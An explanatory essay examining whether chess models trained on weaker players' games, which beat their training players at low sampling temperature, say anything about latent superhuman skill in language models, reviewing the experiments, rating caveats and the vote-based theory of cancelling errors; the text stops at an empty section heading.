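# How far chess results generalize to latent superhuman skill in text predictors

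## What is the claim about text predictors, and how is chess meant to support it?

A text predictor is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a sequence that people wrote, such as prose or the record of a chess game. Large language models begin as text predictors. They are called base models until developers train them further on rewards or human preferences, so a base model has been trained only to predict what comes next. Contributors are the people whose writing or games make up the training data.

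Several writers on AI think such a model can become better than its best contributor, even though it learns by copying. Some of them also suspect that a language model may have skill above the human level even while its output looks human. Such skill is latent, meaning that the model's internal computation supports it but ordinary samples do not show it. The model's visible skill is the quality of those samples.

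Chess is used in this dispute because people can check whether a model plays better than the players it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the games of weak players and found that some played better than every player in the training data. They named this effect transcendence, meaning that a model trained by imitation earns a higher average score on the contributors' own task than the best contributor does.

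### Prediction and the mixture of contributors

Training software first cuts a text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the example of a medical report that breaks off just before the result of an ammonia test. The model assigns 70 percent to "elevated", 20 percent to "normal" and 10 percent to everything else. The report continues with "normal". The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true token, which is 1.61 here. It would have been 0.36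 if the word had been "elevated".

Suppose that, of all texts with a given beginning x, a share f(y | x) continues with y. A model that outputs h(y | x) pays on average −Σ f(y | x) log h(y | x). This sum has two parts: the entropy of f, which no model can change, and a measure of mismatch between f and h (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that is zero only when the two are equal. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the shares in the data, and those shares are a mixture of people:

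f(y | x) = Σᵢ g(i | x) · fᵢ(y | x)

Here fᵢ is the way contributor i would continue the text, and g(i | x) is the probability that contributor i is writing, given that the text begins with x. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets this weight vary with the context, since a lawyer is more likely than most people to comment on a question of law.

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler theory, in which every contributor has the same weight on every input. The mixture's score is then the plain average of the contributors' scores, which cannot exceed the best contributor's score. So a perfect predictor, sampled without modification, never transcends in their setting. It can if the weights follow expertise, because better-informed contributors then count for more on each input. Real models only approximate a perfect predictor. Most chess positions after about move 16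 occur just once in the data that Zhang and colleagues used, so for a new position the model has to infer what the mixture of players would have done.

### Sampling temperature

What lifts the chess models above their contributors is a change in how software draws moves from the predicted probabilities. A number τ, the temperature, reshapes the probabilities first. Each one goes to the power 1/τ, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one again:

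qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

A temperature of τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lowering τ below 1 makes the likely options more likely and the unlikely ones less likely, and as τ approaches 0, the probability of the top option approaches 1. Raising τ above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose a chess position has one correct move and two possible blunders, A and B. Two players each choose the correct move 45 percent of the time and blunder the other 55 percent, the first always with A and the second always with B. A model that learns equally from both players assigns 45 percent probability to the correct move and 27.5 percent to each blunder. Temperature then changes these probabilities as follows:

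| Temperature | Blunder A | Correct move | Blunder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.5% | 39.0% | 30.5% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 98.6% | 0.7% |

These figures are invented. *Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024), a blog post on the same research, uses a similar toy case. At τ = 1, the model finds the correct move exactly as often as either player. At τ = 0.1, it finds the move almost every time. This gain requires both pooling the two players and lowering the temperature. In a model of the first player only, lowering τ to 0.1 raises the probability of the blunder from 55 to 88 percent.

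Zhang and colleagues print a slightly different formula. It puts the probabilities themselves into an exponential, where the standard formula uses their logarithms, so it does not return the original distribution at τ = 1. Both versions concentrate all the probability on the top option as τ approaches 0, which is the limit that the paper's proofs about majority voting require.

### What a chess rating measures

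To say that a model beats its best contributor, one needs a common scale. Chess has had one for decades. In the Elo system a player A with rating R_A who meets a player B with rating R_B has the expected score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. A lead of 200 points predicts 0.76 points per game. A lead of 500, such as a 1500-rated player has over a 1000-rated one, predicts 0.95. After each game the system raises the number of a player who scored above expectation and lowers that of a player who scored below it. Lichess, the free chess server that supplied the games for Zhang and colleagues, uses a descendant called Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

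Zhang and colleagues discarded every game with a player rated above some cap, trained a model on the rest, and measured whether the model's rating exceeded the cap. But a rating summarizes a player's results, not how the player gets them. A player can gain points just by no longer blundering, without any new ideas.

### The argument that does not need chess

Even before the chess experiment, there was an argument against a human ceiling based on what prediction requires. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) describes a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to choose primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the page from left to right has to factor each product. Yudkowsky grants that no GPT model will manage this for large primes, but he argues that the effort of writing a text doesn't limit the effort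 needed to predict it. The results section of a scientific paper is a more ordinary example. The scientists ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, while the predictor has to work out the result from the description of the method.

Yudkowsky's essay applies the same argument to human error. An actress who can predict your mistakes and act them out need not be as prone to mistakes as you are. The essay does not extend this to chess, but by the same reasoning, a model may predict a weak player's oversight best if its computation registers the threat that the player missed. Its ordinary moves would then be weak even though the computation behind them was stronger.

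In *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, Nardo (2022) argues that human authorship of text does not rule out a predictor learning superhuman skill. The opposing view is that a predictor has no need to learn what nobody knows, such as the genome of the next pandemic virus, because it appears in no text. Nardo replies that people are only the last link in the process that produces text, and that it is better to think of the internet as written by "the entire universe". If the data include many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, then a model lowers its penalty by learning to play like Stockfish, no matter who typed the games in. One could extract the skill by announcing a Stockfish game in the prompt and playing the moves the model predicts. Nardo does not claim that any actual model can learn to play like this.

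The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, has since made the argument with a historical example. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a model that must predict each position of Mars in the journal of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who never found the laws of planetary motion. Training would favour any part of the model that did find them. AGI Friday's 2026 newsletter *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument using doctors who write up a disease they do not understand.

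These examples show what the training objective rewards, which can be very different from what training produces. One analogy from the debate over Yudkowsky's essay is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, but a player can win a third of the games by guessing, so that win rate is no evidence of codebreaking skill. Even the Brahe page includes a note that language models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

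Critics also attacked the essay's closing claim that the training task "is harder than being an actual human", objecting that being a human has no fixed level of difficulty either. Defenders replied that the argument only requires that the objective keep rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That weaker claim seems right, and it is enough to refute the view that a model trained to imitate people cannot, in principle, surpass them. It gives no reason to think that any particular model has done so.

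The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a predictor would become much smarter than a human in the limit, but asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. The loss function (the penalty that training minimises) does not determine the answer. One can ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, or have it predict what a person would say when reasoning through the question step by step. If the second method gives better answers, then much of the model's ability consists of human reasoning steps that it has learned to reproduce, and which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before the limit, so he regarded the question as empirical.

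His distinction affects how far chess results apply to language models. A game record holds moves and a result but none of the players' thoughts, so a chess predictor has no written reasoning to copy, and any analysis it performs is in order to predict. Language models learn from a great deal of written reasoning and may owe much of their skill to it. The chess experiments also leave Nardo's route mostly untested, since their data come from human players with capped ratings and include no engine games that a model could learn stronger play from.

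### Three claims that are easy to run together

The weakest conclusion one might draw from the chess result is the pooling claim, that a model can beat each of its contributors by combining what they contribute. Zhang and Malach imagine a novice facing an auditorium of 1000-rated players who all shout a move. The novice always plays the loudest suggestion, and would play better than any of them even though they suggested every move. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* interprets the chess paper similarly, as a study of how AI channels collective intelligence.

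A stronger conclusion is the hidden-answer claim, that a model holds better answers than it normally outputs. This is already true in a modest sense, because the same network plays better at a low temperature than at τ = 1. The more interesting version is about skill that no reweighting of the output would reveal. Reaching it would take some other form of elicitation, meaning any method that gets a model to use skill it already has. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had something like this in mind when he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that one might ask a good enough predictor what a person of great insight would do. Hidden answers need not be superhuman, though, since a model that plays like a beginner but could play like a club member also has latent skill.

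The novelty claim is the strongest. It holds that the model has skill that no contributor had, and that no group of contributors could have matched by voting or dividing the work. A model that worked out planetary motion from Brahe's journal would meet this standard, unlike the novice in the auditorium. Latent superhuman skill, in the sense that worries or excites people, requires both the hidden-answer claim and the novelty claim. Zhang and colleagues expressly decline to support the novelty claim, writing that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

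### From chess to language

Those who cite chess as evidence about language models seldom spell out the steps. The inference seems to need at least four premises.

1. Errors cancel. Contributors must make different mistakes, so that the right answer collects the largest share even where most individuals miss it. Zhang and colleagues make their explanation conditional on blunders being idiosyncratic. Abreu and colleagues observe that outside their field people often share the same misconceptions, and low-temperature sampling would then make the shared mistake more frequent.

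2. Quality can be scored. In chess, results and engines supply a ground truth, a standard that does not depend on the contributors' opinions. Lowering the temperature makes any model's output more typical of its data. It takes a score to establish that the output has also become better.

3. The narrowness of the domain is not essential. A chess position offers a limited list of legal moves under fixed rules, and players who have the same idea write down the same move. Two people with the same idea about a legal question may share hardly a word. Zhang and colleagues chose chess partly because it is more constrained than natural language.

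4. The effect reaches the top of the skill range. Beating a 1000-rated player is a long way from superhuman chess. A language model's contributors include the best human writers, scientists and lawyers, so the effect would have to appear where the contributors are already strong. In the chess study, models with caps of 1000 and 1300 rose above them and the model with a cap of 1500 did not.

The premises can fail separately. Without a score, for example, a language model might transcend its contributors and nobody would be able to tell. If errors do not cancel, there is no transcendence to detect. Even if all four premises hold, they support less than the inference usually claims. They would show that a language model can outdo its best contributor across the human range, by giving more reliably the answers that some contributors already give. In the three-move example, each player already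 chose the correct move 45 percent of the time. The novelty claim needs a further premise, that the model can combine what different people know into an answer none of them could have given. Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalization, and the voting account of the chess result does not involve it.

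## How far have chess models risen above the players they learned from?

Models trained on the games of weak chess players have reached ratings several hundred points above those of the players. Nobody has shown the same for a model whose training data include games by strong players.

### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models, called ChessFormers, on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 50 million parameters. The games came from the public Lichess archive for January to October 2023, which holds about a billion games.

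A ChessFormer receives each game as a string of characters in standard chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", with the result at the end. It receives no board, rules or ratings, so it has to infer where every piece stands from the moves alone. It can also output illegal moves and strings that are not moves. Zhang and colleagues gave it five attempts per turn and counted the game as lost if none was legal.

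The models played Stockfish rather than people, so Zhang and colleagues first measured Stockfish's strength on the Lichess scale. They set it to strength levels 1, 3 and 5, with a tenth of a second per move, and had it play several hundred games on Lichess against Maia bots, older models that also imitate human players. The three levels were rated 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of 45, 45 and 59 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level.

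Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, although the paper later gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. The 1000 model therefore exceeded its cap by roughly 450 to 500 points, and the 1300 model by about 200. As the theory predicts, they exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The 1500 model did not exceed its cap.

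### What improves at a low temperature

Zhang and colleagues also checked which moves got better. They took 100 games the 1000 model played against Stockfish level 1 at a temperature of 0.001. For each move, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same position at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. They compared a temperature of 0.75 in the same way.

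| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Plays the engine's best move | Plays one of its top three | Plays one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The chance of winning rises by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and the model makes about 38 moves in a game. The gain exceeds 5 points in some positions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model improves a lot in a few positions rather than slightly in many. This fits the way weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. In one of their examples, White has pinned a black rook to the queen, and Black loses a lot of material unless the rook goes to e4. As the temperature falls, the model settles on that move. Zhang and colleagues do not say what share of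 the total gain comes from positions like this, so it is hard to know how few positions account for most of it.

At the lowest temperature, the model plays more steadily but still at an amateur level. It misses the engine's first choice on seven moves out of ten, and a third of its moves fall outside the engine's top five. Against Stockfish's level 1, it would be expected to lose more often than it wins.

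### Why the 1500 model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity in the data. They describe a 1000-rated player as roughly a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, so removing the mistakes leaves 1500-level play. They argue that removing a 1500-rated player's mistakes gains little, because scattered mistakes are not all that separates that player from a 2000-rated one. This would also explain why the 1000 and 1300 models ended up at about the same level.

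To test the explanation, the researchers sampled a million games from each dataset and kept the positions for which they had more than 100 recorded moves. For each position, they measured how evenly the players' choices spread over the legal moves, using the entropy of the choices divided by its maximum for that number of legal moves. The choices varied most in the 1000 dataset and least in the 1500 dataset, as they should if the explanation is right.

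This is weaker support than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they write that it confirms their hypothesis. The common positions are openings, early middlegames and endgames, so the measurement leaves out most of the middlegame, where many blunders happen. A more basic problem is that better players agree more often because they more often find the same good move. The three datasets differ in both skill and diversity, so comparing them cannot show which of the two matters. That would require datasets from equally strong players who differ in how varied their play is, and the chess experiments include no such comparison.

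Alternatively, something common to all three models, such as their small size, may have held them near 1500. Two later studies are evidence against size as the cause. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) further trained the three ChessFormers on grandmasters' games, along with a model of the same size that Adam Karvonen had trained on Lichess games without a rating cap. The versions built on Karvonen's model were clearly the strongest. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) tested Karvonen's model and the 1500 ChessFormer against the same version of Stockfish and rated them at 1873 and 1733, respectively. A network of this size can therefore play better than the 1500 ChessFormer did if it is trained on different games.

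The rating of 1733 is odd because it is 233 points above the cap this model supposedly failed to beat, but it does not overturn the original result. Badanin used Stockfish's built-in strength limit, set to 2000, and warns that the resulting scale is neither a Lichess nor a FIDE (international chess federation) rating scale. He may also have used different weights, since his file has 1,030,000 in its name, apparently a step count, while Zhang and colleagues list 100,000 training steps.

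The two tests also treat illegal moves differently. Badanin's software considers only legal moves, while in the original test a ChessFormer lost the game if it failed to find a legal move in five attempts. The extra attempts would have helped little at a temperature of 0.001, since the model would nearly always repeat the same move. Frisoni and colleagues measured the effect of such a rule. Against the weakest Stockfish level, their five best models averaged 64.1 percent of the points when any illegal move lost the game and 77.1 percent when software ruled illegal moves out, a difference of about 110 points by the Elo formula. So the 1500 ChessFormer may have chosen better moves than its published rating suggests, and lost games because it could not keep track of the board.

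### How far to trust the ratings

Sampling error is too small to explain the main result. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1450 should score 0.36 points per game against Stockfish's level 1, 0.09 against level 3 and 0.02 against level 5, so almost all the information about such a player comes from the 100 games against level 1. Zhang and colleagues report 95 percent intervals. Badanin puts the 95 percent margin for 100 games at about 70 points, and the calibration of Stockfish adds further error. A total margin of 80 or 90 points cannot explain a gain of 450, and probably not one of 200. The margin matters more for the 1500 model, because the games would not have revealed an advantage of 50 points over the cap.

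It is less clear that a rating earned against engines means the same as one earned against people. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered one network in Lichess blitz, where each side has only a few minutes for the whole game. It earned a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots. They offer several possible reasons for the gap:

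- People resign lost positions that a bot would play on, and the network sometimes failed to finish off a won game.
- Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so ratings in the two groups may have drifted apart.
- Bots may punish the network's occasional tactical slips more severely than people do.

If resignations and unpunished mistakes also matter at a rating of 1500, the ChessFormers would do better against people than their ratings suggest. But that network is much stronger than any ChessFormer, and low-level Stockfish is an unusual opponent. Frisoni and colleagues explain that it adds random errors to its scores for the leading moves, with larger errors at lower levels. Human mistakes are less random, but Zhang and colleagues report no rated games against people, so their results don't show whether this difference matters.

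Badanin's results show how poorly such ratings can carry over from one opponent to another. Based on their results against Stockfish, his own model, CHSM8, is only 104 rating points stronger than the 1500 ChessFormer. When the two played each other, CHSM8 scored 86.5 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 320 rating points.

Zhang and colleagues address part of this problem by calibrating Stockfish on Lichess itself, against bots that have played people there, but the clock may introduce another distortion. Badanin reports that 24.5 percent of Lichess blitz games end because a player runs out of time. A bot that moves within a fraction of a second wins some of those games from positions it would otherwise have lost. Those wins would raise the Maia bots' ratings, and through them the ratings of Stockfish and the ChessFormers. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the clock or mention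 filtering their training games by speed.

They also leave out the possibility that a capped dataset includes strong players. Ratings lag behind the skill of players who have just opened an account or are improving fast, and some people lose on purpose to keep their rating low. In principle, one underrated expert is enough to spoil the comparison, but such players probably explain little of the result. *Maia-2* (2024) gives 1500 as the initial rating on Lichess, so a newcomer would have to lose many games before entering the 1000 or 1300 dataset. New accounts should therefore affect the 1500 model most, but that model showed no gain. A few experts would also have little weight in what amounts to a majority vote. They could matter more if the model detects strong play from the moves so far and continues in the same style, which depends on whether chess models track a player's skill.

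### Maia, and ratings earned among people

People can play the Maia bots on Lichess, so the bots provide a check that does not rely on Stockfish. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced them in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). They trained nine models, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Unlike a ChessFormer, a Maia model receives the position on the board. It chooses its move without searching through the positions that might follow. McIlroy-Young and colleagues left search out because it made the models worse at predicting what people would play.

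The lowest model learned from players rated 1100 to 1200. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports its Lichess blitz rating as 1487, and *ChessArena* (2025), a test of language models at chess, puts it at about 1600. The model therefore showed the effect before anyone built a ChessFormer, and Zhang and Malach write that it was the main inspiration for their study.

A later experiment found a smaller gain. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) reports 7,483 blitz games between several systems and 2,412 people on Lichess. One system used whichever of the nine Maia models was closest to the opponent's rating. Against people rated about 1100, it performed like a player rated 1251, well below the public bot rating of 1487. A bot's public rating comes from games against opponents of many levels over a long period, while the 1251 figure comes only from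 opponents near the bot's own band, and it is hard to say which better reflects its strength.

The same system performed at 2138 against people rated about 2500. Since the Maia series ends at 1900, the 1900 model, which learned from players rated 1900 to 2000, must have played those games. Taken at face value, this is a gain of 140 to 240 points, which suggests that the effect continues above 1500. The estimate is rough, though, because it rests on games against much stronger players, and the system scored only 12.5 percent of the points against opponents rated above 2400. There is no similar figure for the 1500 model, because Zhang and colleagues used it to calibrate Stockfish but did not publish its rating.

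### Learning from strong players

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues ran that experiment mainly to test their own system, Allie. It is a 355-million-parameter transformer trained on 91 million Lichess blitz games from 2022, with roughly equal numbers from each rating level. Each game in the data begins with both players' ratings, so a user can prompt Allie to play like someone rated 2500, about where grandmaster play begins.

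Against people rated about 2500, Allie performed at 2136 when it drew its moves at a temperature of 1 and at 2260 when it always played its most probable move. Removing the randomness therefore still added 124 points near the top of the human range, but Allie remained 240 points below the level it was supposed to imitate. The version without randomness lost 75 percent of its games against players rated above 2400. It performed at 1799 against players rated about 1100, but that figure is a poor measure of its strength because it corresponds to winning nearly every game.

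Allie did reach its target with search. During training it also learned to predict the winner from a given position, using only the results of human games. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues combined those predictions with its move probabilities to explore possible continuations, and made it explore more in positions where a person would think longer. This version performed at 2528. A model can therefore play about as well as 2500-rated people without learning from an engine, but Allie needed search to do so, and plain next-move prediction involves none. Even 2528 is probably not above the best players Allie learned from, since the games used to test its predictions include some by players rated as high as 2900.

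Badanin trained CHSM8, a transformer with 210 million parameters, without weak players in the data. Both players were rated at least 1800 in all 1.07 billion of its Lichess training games. The model always plays its most probable legal move. It reached about 1700 on Badanin's scale within the first 5 percent of training, then improved slowly to 1837. Further training on games involving players rated 2200 or more raised it to 1890.

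Badanin then made 14 copies of the stronger model and trained each on the games of a different famous player, ten current and four historical. All 14 copies stayed within 40 points of 1890. The Magnus Carlsen version reached 1903. The Hikaru Nakamura version improved most at predicting its player's moves, but it also lost the most strength, falling to 1850.

These numbers can be compared with one another, though not with Lichess ratings, and they show how little CHSM8 gained from better teachers. This is probably because much of a grandmaster's strength comes from calculation, which the record of moves leaves out. A model can learn that Carlsen often sacrifices a pawn in a certain kind of position without being able to check whether the sacrifice works in the position it faces. Badanin makes a similar point about his versions of CHSM8 that follow written instructions. When told to attack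 and sacrifice material, they do so and lose more games.

Frisoni and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model, each on the games of a different grandmaster. The grandmasters had between about 1,200 and 11,000 games each, and the average rating in those games was 2817. Every copy became stronger than the original model, which had scored 54.1 percent against Stockfish's weakest level. The best copy scored 65.6 percent. The researchers then joined the five best copies into one network, with an added component that picks two of them at each step depending on the position. The combined network scored about 69 percent, 15 points more than the original model.

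This result looks a little like transcendence because the combination beats each of its parts. It also beat networks of the same design whose parts had learned from random portions of the same games, so some of the gain seems to come from keeping the grandmasters' games separate. But the network surpassed only copies of the grandmasters. The real ones would almost never lose to an opponent that loses three points in ten to Stockfish's weakest setting. Frisoni and colleagues also estimate ratings for their models, but advise against comparing these with ratings on online platforms.

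### Networks that learned from an engine

The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to a 2895 rating without search learned from a superhuman engine, so it does not show that a network can reach grandmaster level by learning from ordinary online games. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from ten million human games but ignored the moves that people had played. They used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion labelled examples, and trained the network to predict those estimates. The network remained weaker than Stockfish. Against bots on Lichess it reached 2299, while Stockfish reached 2713 with the settings that had produced the labels.

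The experiment is still relevant to imitation, because it shows what a network without search can learn. Badanin tested versions of this network on his own scale, and even the smallest, with 9 million parameters, reached 2403. His 210-million-parameter CHSM8 reached 1837. The best human-move predictor he tested, a successor to Maia called Maia-3, reached 2271 when set to imitate players rated 2800. Lack of size therefore doesn't explain why the human-trained models remain below grandmaster level. The engine's labels contain more information, partly because they cover every legal move, while a game record contains only the move that was played.

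Comparing Badanin's ratings with other ratings of the same systems gives a rough guess at where Maia-3 would stand among people. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues scored 2505 on Badanin's scale, 390 points below its Lichess rating against humans. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimate a rating of 2697 for QUEEN, a language model they connected to a chess engine's neural network. That is 343 points above Badanin's measurement of 2354. Adding 343 to 390 points to Maia-3's rating would put it between about 2610 and 2660, still below the 2730 that Bhaskar and colleagues give as the median Lichess blitz rating of grandmasters. The conversion is generous, and it would also put the 1500 ChessFormer above 2000, which is hard to reconcile with the original measurement.

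### General language models

A general language model was probably trained on many games by grandmasters and engines, so it learns from much stronger players than a ChessFormer does. Its ability to play chess still surprised people at first, because nobody had set out to teach it the game. The best-known early case is OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which could continue a game written in standard notation. Ruoss and colleagues report that it had a rating of 1755 against bots on Lichess and solved 66.5 percent of their 10,000 puzzles. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that it correctly predicted people's moves 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.6 percent for the Maia models and 55.7 percent for Allie.

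Progress after that was uneven. Ruoss and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their comparison because Nicholas Carlini had found that it struggled to finish a game without making an illegal move. According to Badanin, none of the language models tested in ChessArena in 2025 beat the 1100 Maia model.

More recent models do considerably better. Bhaskar and colleagues rate GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201. Both ratings are far above the average online player's but more than 500 points below the median grandmaster's. Neither model is a base model, so even higher ratings would not show what prediction alone can achieve.

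Another test rated Gemini 3.1 Pro more than a thousand points lower. The blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) quotes a rating of 1149 from the website ChessBench. The post is a weak source, since Claude wrote the summary that contains the figures. It reports that the model forfeited up to 8.5 percent of its games through illegal moves, which is too few to explain the gap, so the two rating scales probably differ as well. Illegal moves seem to be a large part of the difficulty for some models. According to the post, Claude Opus produced a legal move 8 percent of the time on its own and 73 percent of the time when given a list of legal moves.

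The table below lists the main systems. Ratings are directly comparable only where the opponents and the scale are the same.

| System | What it learned from | Measured strength | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | Players rated up to 1000 | About 1450 to 1500, against Stockfish calibrated on Lichess | No |
| ChessFormer 1300 | Players rated up to 1300 | About 1500, same test | No |
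| ChessFormer 1500 | Players rated up to 1500 | Not above 1500, same test; 1733 on Badanin's scale | No |
| Maia 1100 | Players rated 1100 to 1200 | 1487 in Lichess blitz; 1251 against people rated about 1100 | No |
| Maia 1900 | Players rated 1900 to 2000 | 2138 against people rated about 2500 | No |
| Allie, most probable move | Players of all levels, set to imitate 2500 | 2260 against people rated about 2500 | No |
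| Allie with search | Players of all levels | 2528 against people rated about 2500 | Yes |
| Mixture of Masters | Lichess players without a cap, then grandmasters | About 69% of points against Stockfish's weakest level | No |
| CHSM8 | Players rated 1800 or more | 1837 on Badanin's scale | No |
| CHSM8, single-player versions | As above, then players rated 2200 or more, then one famous player each | 1850 to 1910 on Badanin's scale | No |
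| Maia-3 | Human games, set to imitate 2800 | 2271 on Badanin's scale | No |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | Stockfish's estimates for every legal move | 2895 against people and 2299 against bots on Lichess; 2505 on Badanin's scale | No |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | General text | 1755 against bots on Lichess | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General text, then further training | 2201 according to Bhaskar and colleagues; 1149 according to ChessBench | No chess engine |

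## Why does pooling help, and do errors in language cancel as they do in chess?

Zhang and colleagues explain the ChessFormers' gains as the effect of a vote among weak players, which improves play only if those players blunder in different ways. The proofs behind this explanation assume that variety, so data are needed to establish whether it exists in chess, or in the text that language models learn from.

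### Averages and votes

When k contributors have equal weight on every input, the mixture that a perfect predictor reproduces is a plain average:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

Let R(f) be the average score of someone who answers according to f. To compute it, one multiplies the score of each answer by the answer's probability, adds up the products, and averages the result over all inputs. Averaging the probabilities therefore just averages the scores:

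R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

A model trained on the moves of three players who find the best move 30, 40 and 50 percent of the time will find it 40 percent of the time. Sampling from this model at a temperature of 1 amounts to picking one of them at random before each move and letting that player choose.

The inequality does not apply to a model that always picks the most probable answer. If the best move has 40 percent of the probability and every other move has less, the model plays the best move every time rather than 40 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats its best contributor at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always picking the most probable answer beats that contributor. They call this rule a majority vote, but an answer can win with far less than half the support if every other answer has less.

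That leaves open when the top answer is the right one. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is in two cases.

One case is a single noisy expert, who knows the best answer to everything but guesses at random a share ρ of the time. The guesses are spread evenly over all possible answers, including the best one, so the best answer is always the most likely. Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves and the expert guesses 99 percent of the time. The expert then plays the best move with a probability of 4.3 percent and each of the others with a probability of 3.3 percent. A model that learned from this expert and always played the expert's most likely move would play perfectly, even though the expert is nearly always wrong. One person is enough in this case, because their random errors cancel over many games.

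The other case is a group of complementary experts. Each gives the best answer in one area and guesses evenly everywhere else. The test covers at least two areas, so no expert is perfect on it. With ten experts and 30 possible moves, nine experts are guessing in any given position. Each wrong move gets 3 percent of the total and the best move gets 13 percent, so a vote again finds the best move every time.

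Both results depend on the guesses being spread evenly. If the nine ignorant experts are drawn to the same wrong move, then by the same arithmetic they need to choose it only a little over 14 percent of the time for it to overtake the best move.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the mistakes were less artificial. Five experts sorted random inputs into ten classes, each using a distorted copy of the correct rule. A model learned from 10,000 examples, each labeled by one randomly chosen expert. It beat the best of the five when the temperature was low and the distortions were large. But the distortions were independent, so here too nothing made the experts likely to make the same mistakes.

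### What a shared error does to the vote

Suppose players find the best move 40 percent of the time in positions that offer three possible errors. The table compares a position where the errors scatter with one where half the players make the same error.

| Position | Best move | Most common error | Each other error | Best move at τ = 0.5 | Best move at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors scatter | 40% | 20% | 20% | 57.1% | 99.7% |
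| One error dominates | 40% | 50% | 5% | 38.6% | 9.7% |

The players are equally good in both positions. But as the temperature approaches 0, the model becomes certain to play the best move if the players' errors are spread across different moves, and certain to play an error if that error is more common than the best move.

Suppose a share s of all positions contain a dominant error. The vote gets those positions wrong and the rest right, so it scores 1 − s. With s = 0.15 it scores 85 percent, which is more than twice the score of players who are right 40 percent of the time but less than that of players who are right 90 percent of the time. Players could reach 90 percent even with dominant errors in 15 percent of positions, for example by finding the best move 40 percent of the time in those positions and 98.8 percent of the time elsewhere.

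More generally, if equally good contributors are right in a share a of cases, the vote beats them when s is smaller than their error rate, 1 − a. A vote can make at most twice as many mistakes as the average contributor, because a wrong answer can win only on inputs where the contributors are wrong at least half the time.

This suggests why the gain may vanish among strong players. Practice probably removes careless slips first, leaving positions that a whole class of players misjudges, perhaps because they all learned the same rule of thumb or cannot calculate far enough ahead. In that case 1 − a falls towards s as players improve, and the vote has fewer errors to correct. The ChessFormer trained on players rated up to 1500 may have reached that point. The point cannot be at the same rating for all models, since Allie still gained 124 rating points near the top of the human range when it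 stopped choosing moves at random.

Variety can matter more than strength in such a vote. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a diverse team of programs playing the board game Go outperformed uniform teams of individually stronger programs.

The example treats every move as either right or wrong. In a real game several moves may be equally good, and one blunder can do more damage than ten small inaccuracies. Still, the example helps interpret the ChessFormer results. If weak players were perfect players with random noise, the 1000 model would nearly always choose the engine's best move at a temperature near 0, but it missed that move seven times out of ten. Many of its other choices were no doubt harmless, and the model doesn't predict its players perfectly. But pooling seems to have removed some serious blunders while leaving most of the players' limitations in place.

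### Do chess players make the same mistakes?

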